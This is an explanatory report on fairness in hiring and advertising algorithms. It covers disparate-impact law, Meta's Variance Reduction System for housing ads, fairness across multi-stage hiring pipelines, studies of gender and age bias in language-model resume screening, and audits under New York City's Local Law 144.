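These results apply to the best possible rules, so a badly designed system could do worse. They also depend on the lender being free to change how many people it approves. An employer with a fixed number of jobs to fill can't hire fewer people from both groups, so leveling down is a greater risk in lending than in this kind of hiring.

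### The law after the ban

The 1991 Act did not remove the pressure that had led to score conversion. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a test that disproportionately excludes one group can violate Title VII even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the test is related to the job. The 1991 Act wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into the statute. An employer whose test produces a large gap between groups can defend the test or look for a better one, but it cannot adjust the scores by race or sex.

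Abandoning a test after seeing the results is also legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and it lacked that evidence.

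Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close charges based only on disparate impact. Workers can still bring these claims themselves, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In June 2025, the Supreme Court also held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than others when they claim discrimination. Employers therefore have less reason to fear a federal case over a gap between groups, but more reason to fear being sued for trying to correct it.

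EU law is more permissive of preferences in close decisions. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that favored women over equally qualified men in grades where women were underrepresented, as long as an individual man's circumstances could still decide the outcome in his favor. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred candidates of the underrepresented sex even if they were less qualified. A converted score that ranks one applicant above another with a clearly better record would be hard to defend under that ruling.

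### The cases for and against correction

The National Academies committee concluded that a test's inadequacies should not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination". The strength of its case depends on how little the test could predict. A very large percentile difference corresponded to a modest difference in the chance of good work, and raw-score ranking would have excluded nearly all minority applicants for a slight gain in performance. Supporters of preferential treatment also point out that it is not new, since the Employment Service gives veterans priority in referrals.

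In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the idea that fairness requires calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It deems 194 men and 66 women qualified, and it is right about 84% of those men but only 27% of those women. Few people would say the committee is biased against men, so he concludes that a lack of calibration need not be unfair. He is therefore open, in principle, to correcting unequal error rates even if that worsens calibration.

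The example is persuasive about calibration but less so about score conversion, because someone could accept the imagined committee's procedure and still object to the Employment Service's. The committee would make the same decision about an application if the applicant's sex were different, and its amplification of about −6 points results from ordinary mistakes. The Employment Service gave people with the same raw score different percentiles because of their race.

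The main argument against correction is that it is unfair to the applicant who loses a place. A White applicant with a higher raw score and slightly better predicted performance could miss a referral without having discriminated against anyone, and the person referred instead might not have personally suffered discrimination. Able White applicants with low scores were harmed by the same weakness in the test but got no help. Defenders reply that discrimination operated against whole groups, so a remedy limited to identified victims would leave much of the harm in place.

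Opponents also worry that correcting scores can mislead people. Employers who received converted percentiles could easily assume that equal percentiles meant equal test performance, and the National Academies committee called the failure to tell applicants about the separate scales "deceptive". Reporting both scores would have solved that problem, but it would also have shown every employer how much of an applicant's rank came from the conversion.

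## Meta's limits on skewed delivery of housing advertisements

While the Employment Service aimed at equal referral rates, a later settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta aimed at something closer to zero bias amplification. Meta agreed to keep the mix of people who see a housing ad close to the mix eligible to see it. Here, the preferred outcome is seeing the ad, and the eligible audience takes the place of the recorded labels.

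### The 2022 settlement

An ad's audience can become skewed during targeting, when the advertiser sets criteria for who may see the ad, or during delivery, when Meta's software chooses which of those people see it. The Justice Department sued Meta over both in June 2022. It alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In its announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the department called this its first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Act.

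Meta denied all wrongdoing, but under the settlement it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time. It stopped letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and it agreed not to offer them targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects skews in delivery by sex and estimated race. Meta later chose to apply the VRS to employment and credit ads as well.

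### How the system measures a skew

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. For each housing ad, Meta makes the following calculation once for sex and once for race:

1. Count all the ads that members of the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days, and find each group's share. These shares are the baseline.
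2. Count the times Meta showed the housing ad, which are its impressions, and find each group's share of those.
3. Subtract one share from the other for each group, ignore the signs, add up the results and halve the total.

variance = ½ × sum of |share of baseline − share of impressions|

This "variance" is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, not variance in the statistical sense. Suppose the baseline is 50% White, 20% Hispanic, 20% African American and 10% other, and the impressions are split 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%. Matching the baseline would require moving 5% of impressions from the White group to the Hispanic group and 5% to the African American group, so the variance is 10%.

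Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and leaves out people whose sex it doesn't know. It does not record race, so it estimates race from surnames and addresses with BISG, the method that auditors of lenders use, and assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50%. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Guidehouse, the company that reviews Meta's compliance, found in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold but accepted that threshold as standard practice.

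Wrong race labels can hide part of a skew, as in audits of lenders. If an audience has only Black and White users, and the method mislabels 20% of the Black users and 5% of the White users, a true variance of 12% would be measured as 9% and pass a 10% limit.

### How Meta changes who sees an ad

When a user is about to see an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill the space. An ad's value in the auction is roughly the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance that the user will act on the ad, such as by clicking, plus a quality score. If the predicted chance of a click is higher for men, an ad can go mostly to men even though the advertiser's targeting criteria were neutral.

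VRS corrects this by multiplying the ad's bid, a method Meta's engineers describe in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). VRS uses one controller for sex and another for race. Each receives a numerical summary of the user's past activity and the latest noisy measurement of which groups have had too few impressions. If both controllers output an increase, the system raises the bid by a fixed factor, large enough to put the ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a stronger version, lowers it enough to put the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time.

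Neither controller receives the user's own sex or race, and the summary of activity leaves out data that directly reveal them. But Meta trained the controllers to raise bids where this would produce more impressions in an underserved group, which they can do only by learning which patterns of activity go with sex and race. Because the adjustment relies on these patterns as a proxy, a woman whose activity looks more typical of men may not receive a correction meant for women.

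Meta tested the system on live ads for two weeks. The stronger version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. When the system did not lower bids, the reductions were 54% for sex and 30% for race.

### Targets and reported results

In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For example, the target for race at the 10% limit rose from 72.2% to 81.0% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The table compares the final targets with Guidehouse's results for May to August 2024.

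| Variance limit | Target, 300+ impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, although about one in seven of the larger ads still had a variance above 10% by race. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures. It also checked Meta's method on an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads. It had no data on real individuals and ran no ads of its own, so it had limited means of checking the totals.

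The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of size. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) use about 33,000 political ads to estimate the possible effect, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the 81% target would allow, the limit would not apply to 79% of all impressions. They present this as a gap in the settlement's terms and do not show that Meta exploited it.

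The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, which cover only the first 20 of the 42 months from January 2023 to the scheduled end. The reports cannot show whether Meta kept meeting the targets after August 2024, or whether it has kept the system now that the agreed term is over.

### An independent test with paired ads

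Imana and colleagues tested VRS from the outside by running the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Because advertisers must declare real housing ads, the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter file, in lists of 30,000 people divided equally by race and sex. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location, taking the Black voters in each list from one set of media markets and the White voters from another. They ran each of the six ads on three audiences for race and three for sex, making 36 pairs. The two ads in a pair went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each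 other, so competition from other advertisers could account for some of the difference within a pair.

The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS.

These figures are low partly because of the method. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS ads themselves, and ads tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. The audiences Meta created by matching the voter lists to user accounts were on average about 43% Black and 57% White, while the VRS ads' impressions were 42% Black and 58% White.

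With VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Without VRS, the hair product ad went disproportionately to Black users and women, so the system reduced its delivery to them. In four of the six comparisons for that ad, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. This is leveling down, as when a lender narrows a gap by refusing people in both groups. The settlement doesn't prevent this, because its targets concern only shares of impressions, which can be met even if total impressions fall.

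Meta's voluntary extension of the limits to employment and credit ads appeared much weaker. Black users made up 43–44% of the people shown the hair product ad when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60–65% with no declaration. This part of the test used only one ad and three audiences, but the difference is large.

Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. So the loss of reach comes from Meta's method, and a more even audience doesn't require it. The comparison is not exact, though, because equal budgets are meant to reach four equal groups, while VRS is meant to match the makeup of the eligible audience. Equal budgets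 also require someone to set spending openly by race and sex, which raises the kind of legal objection that ended the Employment Service's score conversion. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the race estimates it already makes.

### An eligible audience that is 70% men

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women in a city use Facebook, and the targeting criteria for a landlord's ad fit 7,000 of the men and 3,000 of the women. Meta shows the ad 700 times to men and 300 times to women. Men make up 70% of both the eligible audience, which is the baseline, and the ad's impressions, so the variance is zero and the ad meets the target.

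If every eligible person saw the same number of ads in the previous month, and nobody sees this ad twice, it reaches 10% of eligible men and 10% of eligible women, which is demographic parity within the eligible audience. Across the city, it reaches 7% of men and 3% of women. The system does not correct this difference because it arose before delivery began.

Splitting the impressions evenly, 500 each, would give men and women in the city the same 5% chance of seeing the ad, but the variance would be 20%, far above both limits. A split of 800 for men and 200 for women would just meet the 10% limit, although 11.4% of eligible men and only 6.7% of eligible women would see the ad.

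Like Thorndike's rule for employment tests, the target preserves proportions instead of the gap in percentage points. This differs slightly from zero amplification as defined for the bank, because an ad usually reaches only a fraction of eligible people. The target also resembles Zhao and colleagues' constraint on the gender ratios of image labels.

Even within the eligible audience, zero variance can leave exposure unequal, for two reasons:

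- **The baseline counts ads seen, not people.** Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women are eligible, but the men saw an average of 300 ads each in the previous month and the women saw 200. The baseline is then 60% men. With 1,000 impressions and no repeats, zero variance means that 12% of the men and 8% of the women see the ad.
- **The target counts impressions, not people reached.** Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer drawn from the paired-ad study, describes an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. With an even baseline, its variance is zero.

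A housing advertiser cannot target only men, but other targeting criteria can still produce an uneven audience. The paired test shows this on a small scale. The voter lists were half Black and half White, but Meta matched them to accounts unevenly, and VRS left that imbalance almost unchanged in delivery. A landlord who uploaded a list of past customers could start with a much larger skew, and VRS would preserve that too.

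Whether a delivery of 70% men and 30% women looks fair therefore depends on what it is compared with:

| Baseline | Men, women in the baseline | Variance of a 70/30 delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The eligible audience | 70%, 30% | 0% |
| All Facebook users in the city | 50%, 50% | 20%, in favor of men |
| People the software expects to click (invented figures) | 80%, 20% | 10%, in favor of women |

Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline could come from a wider population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They defend using the eligible audience on the grounds that Meta's policies already restrict discriminatory targeting, that the audience does not depend on the ranking algorithms, and that it still reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach. They also say that the target is a form of equal opportunity if meeting the advertiser's criteria makes a person qualified to see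 the ad, but a form of demographic parity if the criteria only roughly describe whom to reach.

The equal opportunity reading is convincing only when the targeting criteria pick out the people who could use the housing. Limiting the ad to a region the landlord serves might do that, but using a list of past customers would not, because many people who aren't on the list could rent the apartment. As with arrest records, if the baseline is unfair, matching it is unfair too.

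The claim of independence from the algorithms is also only partly right. The algorithms do not determine who fits the criteria, but they help determine how many ads each person saw last month, and those counts set the weights. Ebadolahi argues that a nondiscrimination goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery at all.

### Whether predictions of interest stay calibrated

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) changes bids but not the predicted chance that a user will click. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per click, and the software predicts a 2% chance that one man will click and a 1.5% chance that one woman will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 20 cents in the man's auction and 15 cents in the woman's. If VRS multiplies the woman's bid by 1.4, the ad's value in her auction rises to 21 cents, but her predicted chance of clicking is still 1.5%. If the predictions were calibrated for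 women before the adjustment, they remain calibrated immediately after it.

The adjusted value has no such protection. Dividing 21 cents by the original bid would imply a 2.1% chance of a click, which is too high. Precision can also be unequal. If Meta shows the ad to many men and women like these two, 2% of the men and 1.5% of the women will click.

The published evidence does not show whether the click predictions were calibrated by sex or race in the first place. Meta reported that variance fell in its live tests. The data it sends to Guidehouse, the reviewer, contain impressions for each group but no clicks, so Guidehouse cannot test any form of calibration.

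The longer-term effect of VRS is also unknown. If Meta trains its prediction models on clicks from ads it has already shown, VRS changes the training data by changing who sees housing ads. More data on people who rarely saw these ads could make predictions about them more accurate. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because an advertiser running test ads can count the clicks but cannot see the predictions, the bids or the multiplier.

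## A hiring process with several stages

Seeing an advertisement is often only the first step toward a home or a job. An employer usually screens applications, interviews some applicants and then makes offers. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied eight US technology companies where a typical job posting attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed the screening, 7 got through the first interview and 2 received offers. A fairness guarantee at one of these stages may not hold for the whole process.

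### The four-fifths rule

US guidelines on employee selection, issued in 1978, compare groups by the ratio of their selection rates rather than the difference. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of adverse impact, though not proof of illegal discrimination. This four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates and therefore a ratio of one.

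Like parity, the rule ignores who is qualified. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B are qualified, the same numbers as in the loan example. An employer that selects exactly the qualified people has zero bias amplification, but its selection-rate ratio of 0.67 fails the rule. If it selected 600 people from group A, it would have to select at least 480 from group B to pass. Selecting 480 would give a bias amplification of −8 points.

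Ratios multiply from one stage to the next. In the table, group B's pass rate is 0.85 times group A's at every stage.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio since applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed screening | 500 of 1,000 | 425 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Passed interview | 200 of 500 | about 145 of 425 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Received an offer | 100 of 200 | about 61 of 145 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

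Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it.

The gap in percentage points, by contrast, shrinks from 7.5 at screening to 3.9 for offers, which go to 10% of group A and 6.1% of group B. If the base rates are 60% and 40%, offers equal 16.7% of the number of qualified applicants in group A and 15.4% in group B. Group B does slightly worse by this measure, even though bias amplification is about −16 points, which looks like a large correction in its favor. When there are far fewer jobs than qualified people, amplification is negative mainly because the employer rejects almost everyone.

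Ratios at different stages can also compensate for each other. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants competing for 20 interviews and two jobs. With no preference, the expected hires are 1.8 from the majority and 0.2 from the minority. Tripling minority applicants' relative chance of an interview changes this to 1.5 and 0.5, and tripling their relative chance of an offer after the interview has the same effect. They suggest that the public may accept a preference in choosing whom to interview more readily than one in choosing whom to hire.

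### What happens to an equal shortlist

Suppose the employer makes its shortlist with the demographic parity rule from the loan example. It picks 500 people from each group, of whom all 500 in group A and 400 in group B are qualified. An accurate interview then passes only the qualified people, so a 10-point gap between the groups returns.

An auditor who examined only the interview would find zero amplification, because the interviewees' pass rates match their base rates of 100% and 80%. Measured against all applicants, amplification is −10 points, because the equal shortlist removed half of the original gap. It did so by excluding 100 qualified people in group A, who could then not be selected at the interview.

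The gap could be much larger if the employer wanted to minimize interviews per hire. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) point out in *Multi Stage Screening* that such an employer would interview only the group with the higher share of qualified people, however small the difference. Here it would interview only group A, where everyone interviewed is qualified, and hire nobody from group B.

A later stage can also pass on an unfair gap without adding to it. Suppose screening passes all 600 qualified people in group A but only 300 of the 400 in group B, and the interview then passes all 900. Among these 900, the interview makes no mistakes, has equal pass rates and adds no amplification. The whole process still selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, an amplification of +10.

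Parasurama and Ipeirotis looked for the same effect in real hiring data. They used nearly 800,000 applications to train models of how recruiters and hiring managers judged candidates. They then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women for jobs where most applicants were men. On average, women were 31% of the applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they were only 36% of the finalists.

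The simulated manager used the same cutoff for men and women. The women's share fell because the screening software had to go further down its ranking of women than of men to make the shortlist half women. If managers look for the same things as the software, they will reject many of the extra women. If the two judgments were unrelated, half of the finalists would be women, and if they were identical, the equal shortlist would make no difference. The average correlation between the two judgments was 0.43, and it was higher in finance and engineering than in human resources or law.

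Requiring equal numbers is also stricter than requiring demographic parity. These averages imply that a woman was about 2.2 times as likely as a man to reach the shortlist. A shortlisted woman was then about 0.7 times as likely as a shortlisted man to become a finalist, which fails the four-fifths rule. Over both stages, a woman was still about 1.5 times as likely as a man to become a finalist. An auditor could therefore find a bias in either direction, depending on which stage they checked.

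Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose screening for good candidates whom managers tend to overlook. In their simulations, this increased the share of women with little loss of quality. This screening may even improve quality, since two different opinions of a candidate are usually more informative than two similar ones. But the simulations depend on a model that predicted managers' decisions only moderately well. Separate cutoffs for men and women could also conflict with the 1991 ban on adjusting employment tests.

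### Which guarantees carry through

In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019), Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues prove that if every stage has demographic parity among the people who reach it, the final outcome has parity among all applicants. This follows from multiplying the ratios between the groups' pass rates at each stage, which all equal one. The same is true of equal opportunity. If 90% of qualified people in each group pass the screening and 80% of those pass the interview, 72% of qualified people in each group pass both.

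Other guarantees do not carry through so reliably:

| Property of every stage, among the people who reach it | Does the final outcome have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | Equal pass rates multiply to equal selection rates |
| Equal opportunity or equalized odds | Yes, if "qualified" means the same thing throughout | Equal true-positive and false-positive rates also multiply |
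| Equal precision | Yes | The last stage alone determines precision among the people hired |
| Four-fifths rule | No | Ratios that each pass can multiply to one that fails |
| Zero amplification | No | Each stage has a different base-rate gap |
| Full predictive parity | No | People leave at different stages, in proportions that differ by group |

For example, an employer could screen applicants with the matched rates rule from the loan example. The screening would pass 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and 80% of those passed in each group would be qualified. An accurate interview would then pass 480 people from A and 320 from B. Both stages have zero amplification among their own entrants, but the final gap is 16 points, an amplification of −4.

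If the employer screened with the full predictive parity rule instead and used the same interview, everyone it hired would be qualified. But among the people it turned away at either stage, 14.3% of those in group A and 18.2% of those in group B would also be qualified.

The condition about what "qualified" means is easy to violate. Bower and colleagues note that a recruiter may look for a good résumé, but some people who could do the job have poor résumés because nobody taught them how to write one. Suppose 80% of able applicants in group A have good résumés, compared with 50% in group B, and the recruiter passes 90% of applicants with good résumés and nobody else. By the recruiter's standard, the screening gives both groups equal opportunity. But it passes 72% of the able people in group A and only 45% in group B, and an interview with equal opportunity preserves that ratio. An interviewer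 who wanted to compensate might not be able to, because if only one or two people from a minority reach the interview, hiring all of them may not be enough.

Requiring fairness at every stage can also make the final selection worse. When Emelianov and colleagues required parity only at the end, precision was up to 1.6 times as high as when they required it at both of two stages. But requiring parity only at the end could leave a gap between groups of up to 60 points after the first stage. These figures come from three standard datasets that the researchers split artificially into stages. Their model assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how applicants' features relate to being a good candidate.

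Blum and colleagues find no such loss of precision in a different setting, where the tests are fixed and the employer chooses the probability that someone who passes or fails will advance. Suppose a test passes every qualified person in group A, 80% of the qualified people in group B, and half of the unqualified people in both. The employer can equalize opportunity by advancing a random 80% of the people in group A who pass, or by advancing everyone in group B regardless of their result. The first option gives higher precision.

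They prove that an employer can always reach the highest precision compatible with equal opportunity while giving equal opportunity at every stage. Unlike Emelianov and colleagues, they do not fix the number of people to select, so the employer can turn away qualified people at random. The result no longer holds if the employer also wants to avoid rejecting qualified applicants. If the employer cannot use group membership, it may have to ignore the tests altogether to achieve equal opportunity.

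*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) shows that if tests are less reliable for one group, an employer who gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same decision rule will get different outcomes for the two groups.

Group guarantees also don't ensure that similar individuals have similar chances. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer, so each person's prospects depend on who else is on the team. They prove that even a two-stage process can be arbitrarily unfair to individuals, and that simple audits don't detect this. Whoever designs one stage therefore needs to consider the other.

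### Calibration among the people who remain

Plecko and Bareinboim point out that a single cutoff can undo a score's fairness guarantees. Earlier selection can also make the score itself inaccurate, because a test that was calibrated for all applicants may no longer be calibrated for those who remain. In the equal shortlist example, screening raised the base rate from 60% to 100% in one group and from 40% to 80% in the other.

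That depends on how the employer selected them. Suppose a calibrated test gives 200 applicants from each group a 50% chance of being qualified, so 100 in each group are qualified.

| How the employer selects among them | Qualified among those left in A | Qualified among those left in B |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the test score | 50% | 50% |
| A phone interview that passes 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups | 80% | 80% |
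| The same, except that it passes 50% of unqualified people in group B | 80% | 62% |

If the employer selects people by test score alone, the score stays calibrated because the selection adds no information about people with the same score. After a phone interview that works equally well for both groups, a score of 50% is too low, but relabeling it as 80% restores calibration. If the interview is less reliable for group B, the same score corresponds to a different probability in each group, so no single new label is right for both.

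*Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) warns that a model trained only on people who were hired can be unfair to new applicants, even if it met a fairness requirement in training. In the equal shortlist example, everyone shortlisted from group A is qualified, so a model trained on that shortlist could learn to give every group A applicant a score of 100%, although 40% of them are unqualified.

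Parasurama and Ipeirotis faced this problem because managers had judged only shortlisted candidates. They gave more weight to shortlisted candidates who had been unlikely to get that far, so someone with a 10% chance would count ten times. This works only if researchers can estimate those chances and everyone had some chance, because if screening always rejects a certain kind of applicant, the shortlist includes nobody of that kind to give more weight to.

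### Tests with identical résumés

Many employers now use large language models to screen job applicants. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same 120 résumés with different names or pronouns. They asked each model, in separate questions, whether it would hire the person and how much it would pay them.

Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap averaged less than 3 cents on the dollar across industries, and the largest gap in any industry was 11 cents. An audit of the hiring recommendations alone would have found an advantage for women and missed the lower pay. The tests used models as old as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

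This design isolates differential treatment well because only the name or pronoun changes. But it cannot show whether a model would amplify a gap among real applicants. Matching the résumés sets the base-rate gap to zero, whereas real groups may differ in qualifications.

Suppose the base rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and software ignores names and selects everyone with a certain certificate, which 75% of group A and 45% of group B have. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't affect the result, but amplification is +10 points. If the employer then favors group B until the software selects 55% of that group, amplification falls to zero, but a test with identical résumés would detect the preference.

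*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, distinguishes tests that change an applicant's name from audits of the whole hiring process. It warns that "none is a portable fairness certificate".

### Several employers with similar models

Someone looking for work usually applies to several employers and may need only one offer. Even if each employer is fair, the groups can have different chances of getting at least one. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) give an example in *Fairness Under Composition* in which everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance with each application. Half of group A is highly qualified and always succeeds, and the other half succeeds 50% of the time. Each employer selects 75% of both groups, but if everyone applies to two employers, 94% of group B and only 87.5% of group A get at least one offer.

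Dwork and Ilvento also show how competition between advertisers can harm a smaller group without affecting the overall figures. If sellers of household goods outbid an employer for new mothers' attention, the employer may notice that too few women see its job ad and raise its bids for women in general. The ad can then reach men and women equally, but still rarely reach new mothers.

In the example with two applications, the employers decide independently, but employers that use similar models may all reject the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available models, each from a different developer. For 760 simulated vacancies, each model repeatedly chose which of two candidates to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted that candidate as excluded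 if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

The models' base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, excluded 5.6% of candidates. The finished versions excluded 17.3%. The figure would be about 1% if the models decided independently and each was equally likely to favor either candidate, and about 50% if they always agreed.

Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the finished models agreeing more about whose skills and experience suited the job. This agreement helps employers find good candidates, but it means weaker candidates are rejected everywhere. The finished models also excluded 20.1% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones with otherwise identical profiles.

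This study again tests differential treatment, so it does not show whether the models would widen a recorded gap. The models were also fairly small, and the profiles were much shorter than real résumés. But the study does show that testing each model separately is not enough, because the harm depends on how often different models reject the same person.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

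The auditor calculates each group's selection rate or, if the tool produces scores, the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides this by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. The city requires these calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report a ratio below 0.80 and keep using the tool.

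*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports similar calculations for about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The lowest ratio for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.85 by sex and 0.77 by race, but 0.62 for combinations of the two. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring software did better than the nine general-purpose models they tested. They knew which candidates had succeeded, and they report the share of each group that three of the models selected. But they don't give each group's success rate, so their results don't show whether any model amplified a gap.

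The law has the same limitation because an impact ratio measures only selection, so employers can comply without checking calibration, error rates or bias amplification. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, although Bone and colleagues found the clearest disadvantage for age.

The law does not require an audit of the rest of the hiring process either. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search platform to make shortlists. Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, which is close to parity. The shortlists were less equal:

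| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-salary | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| High-salary | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Their absence would not affect any ratio between the groups that do appear.

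Galdón-Clavell, whose firm carries out such audits, argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have found no discrimination. This claim may be too strong, because an auditor of the search platform could have calculated ratios for shortlisting rather than for hiring. The Barcelona data also don't include qualifications or work experience, so they cannot show whether shortlisting amplified an existing gap or just reproduced it.

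Few employers appear to comply with New York's law. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, so the posted audits may not be typical.

An audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025 judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a review of 32 companies, the city had found one case of possible noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post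 an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to report those employers.
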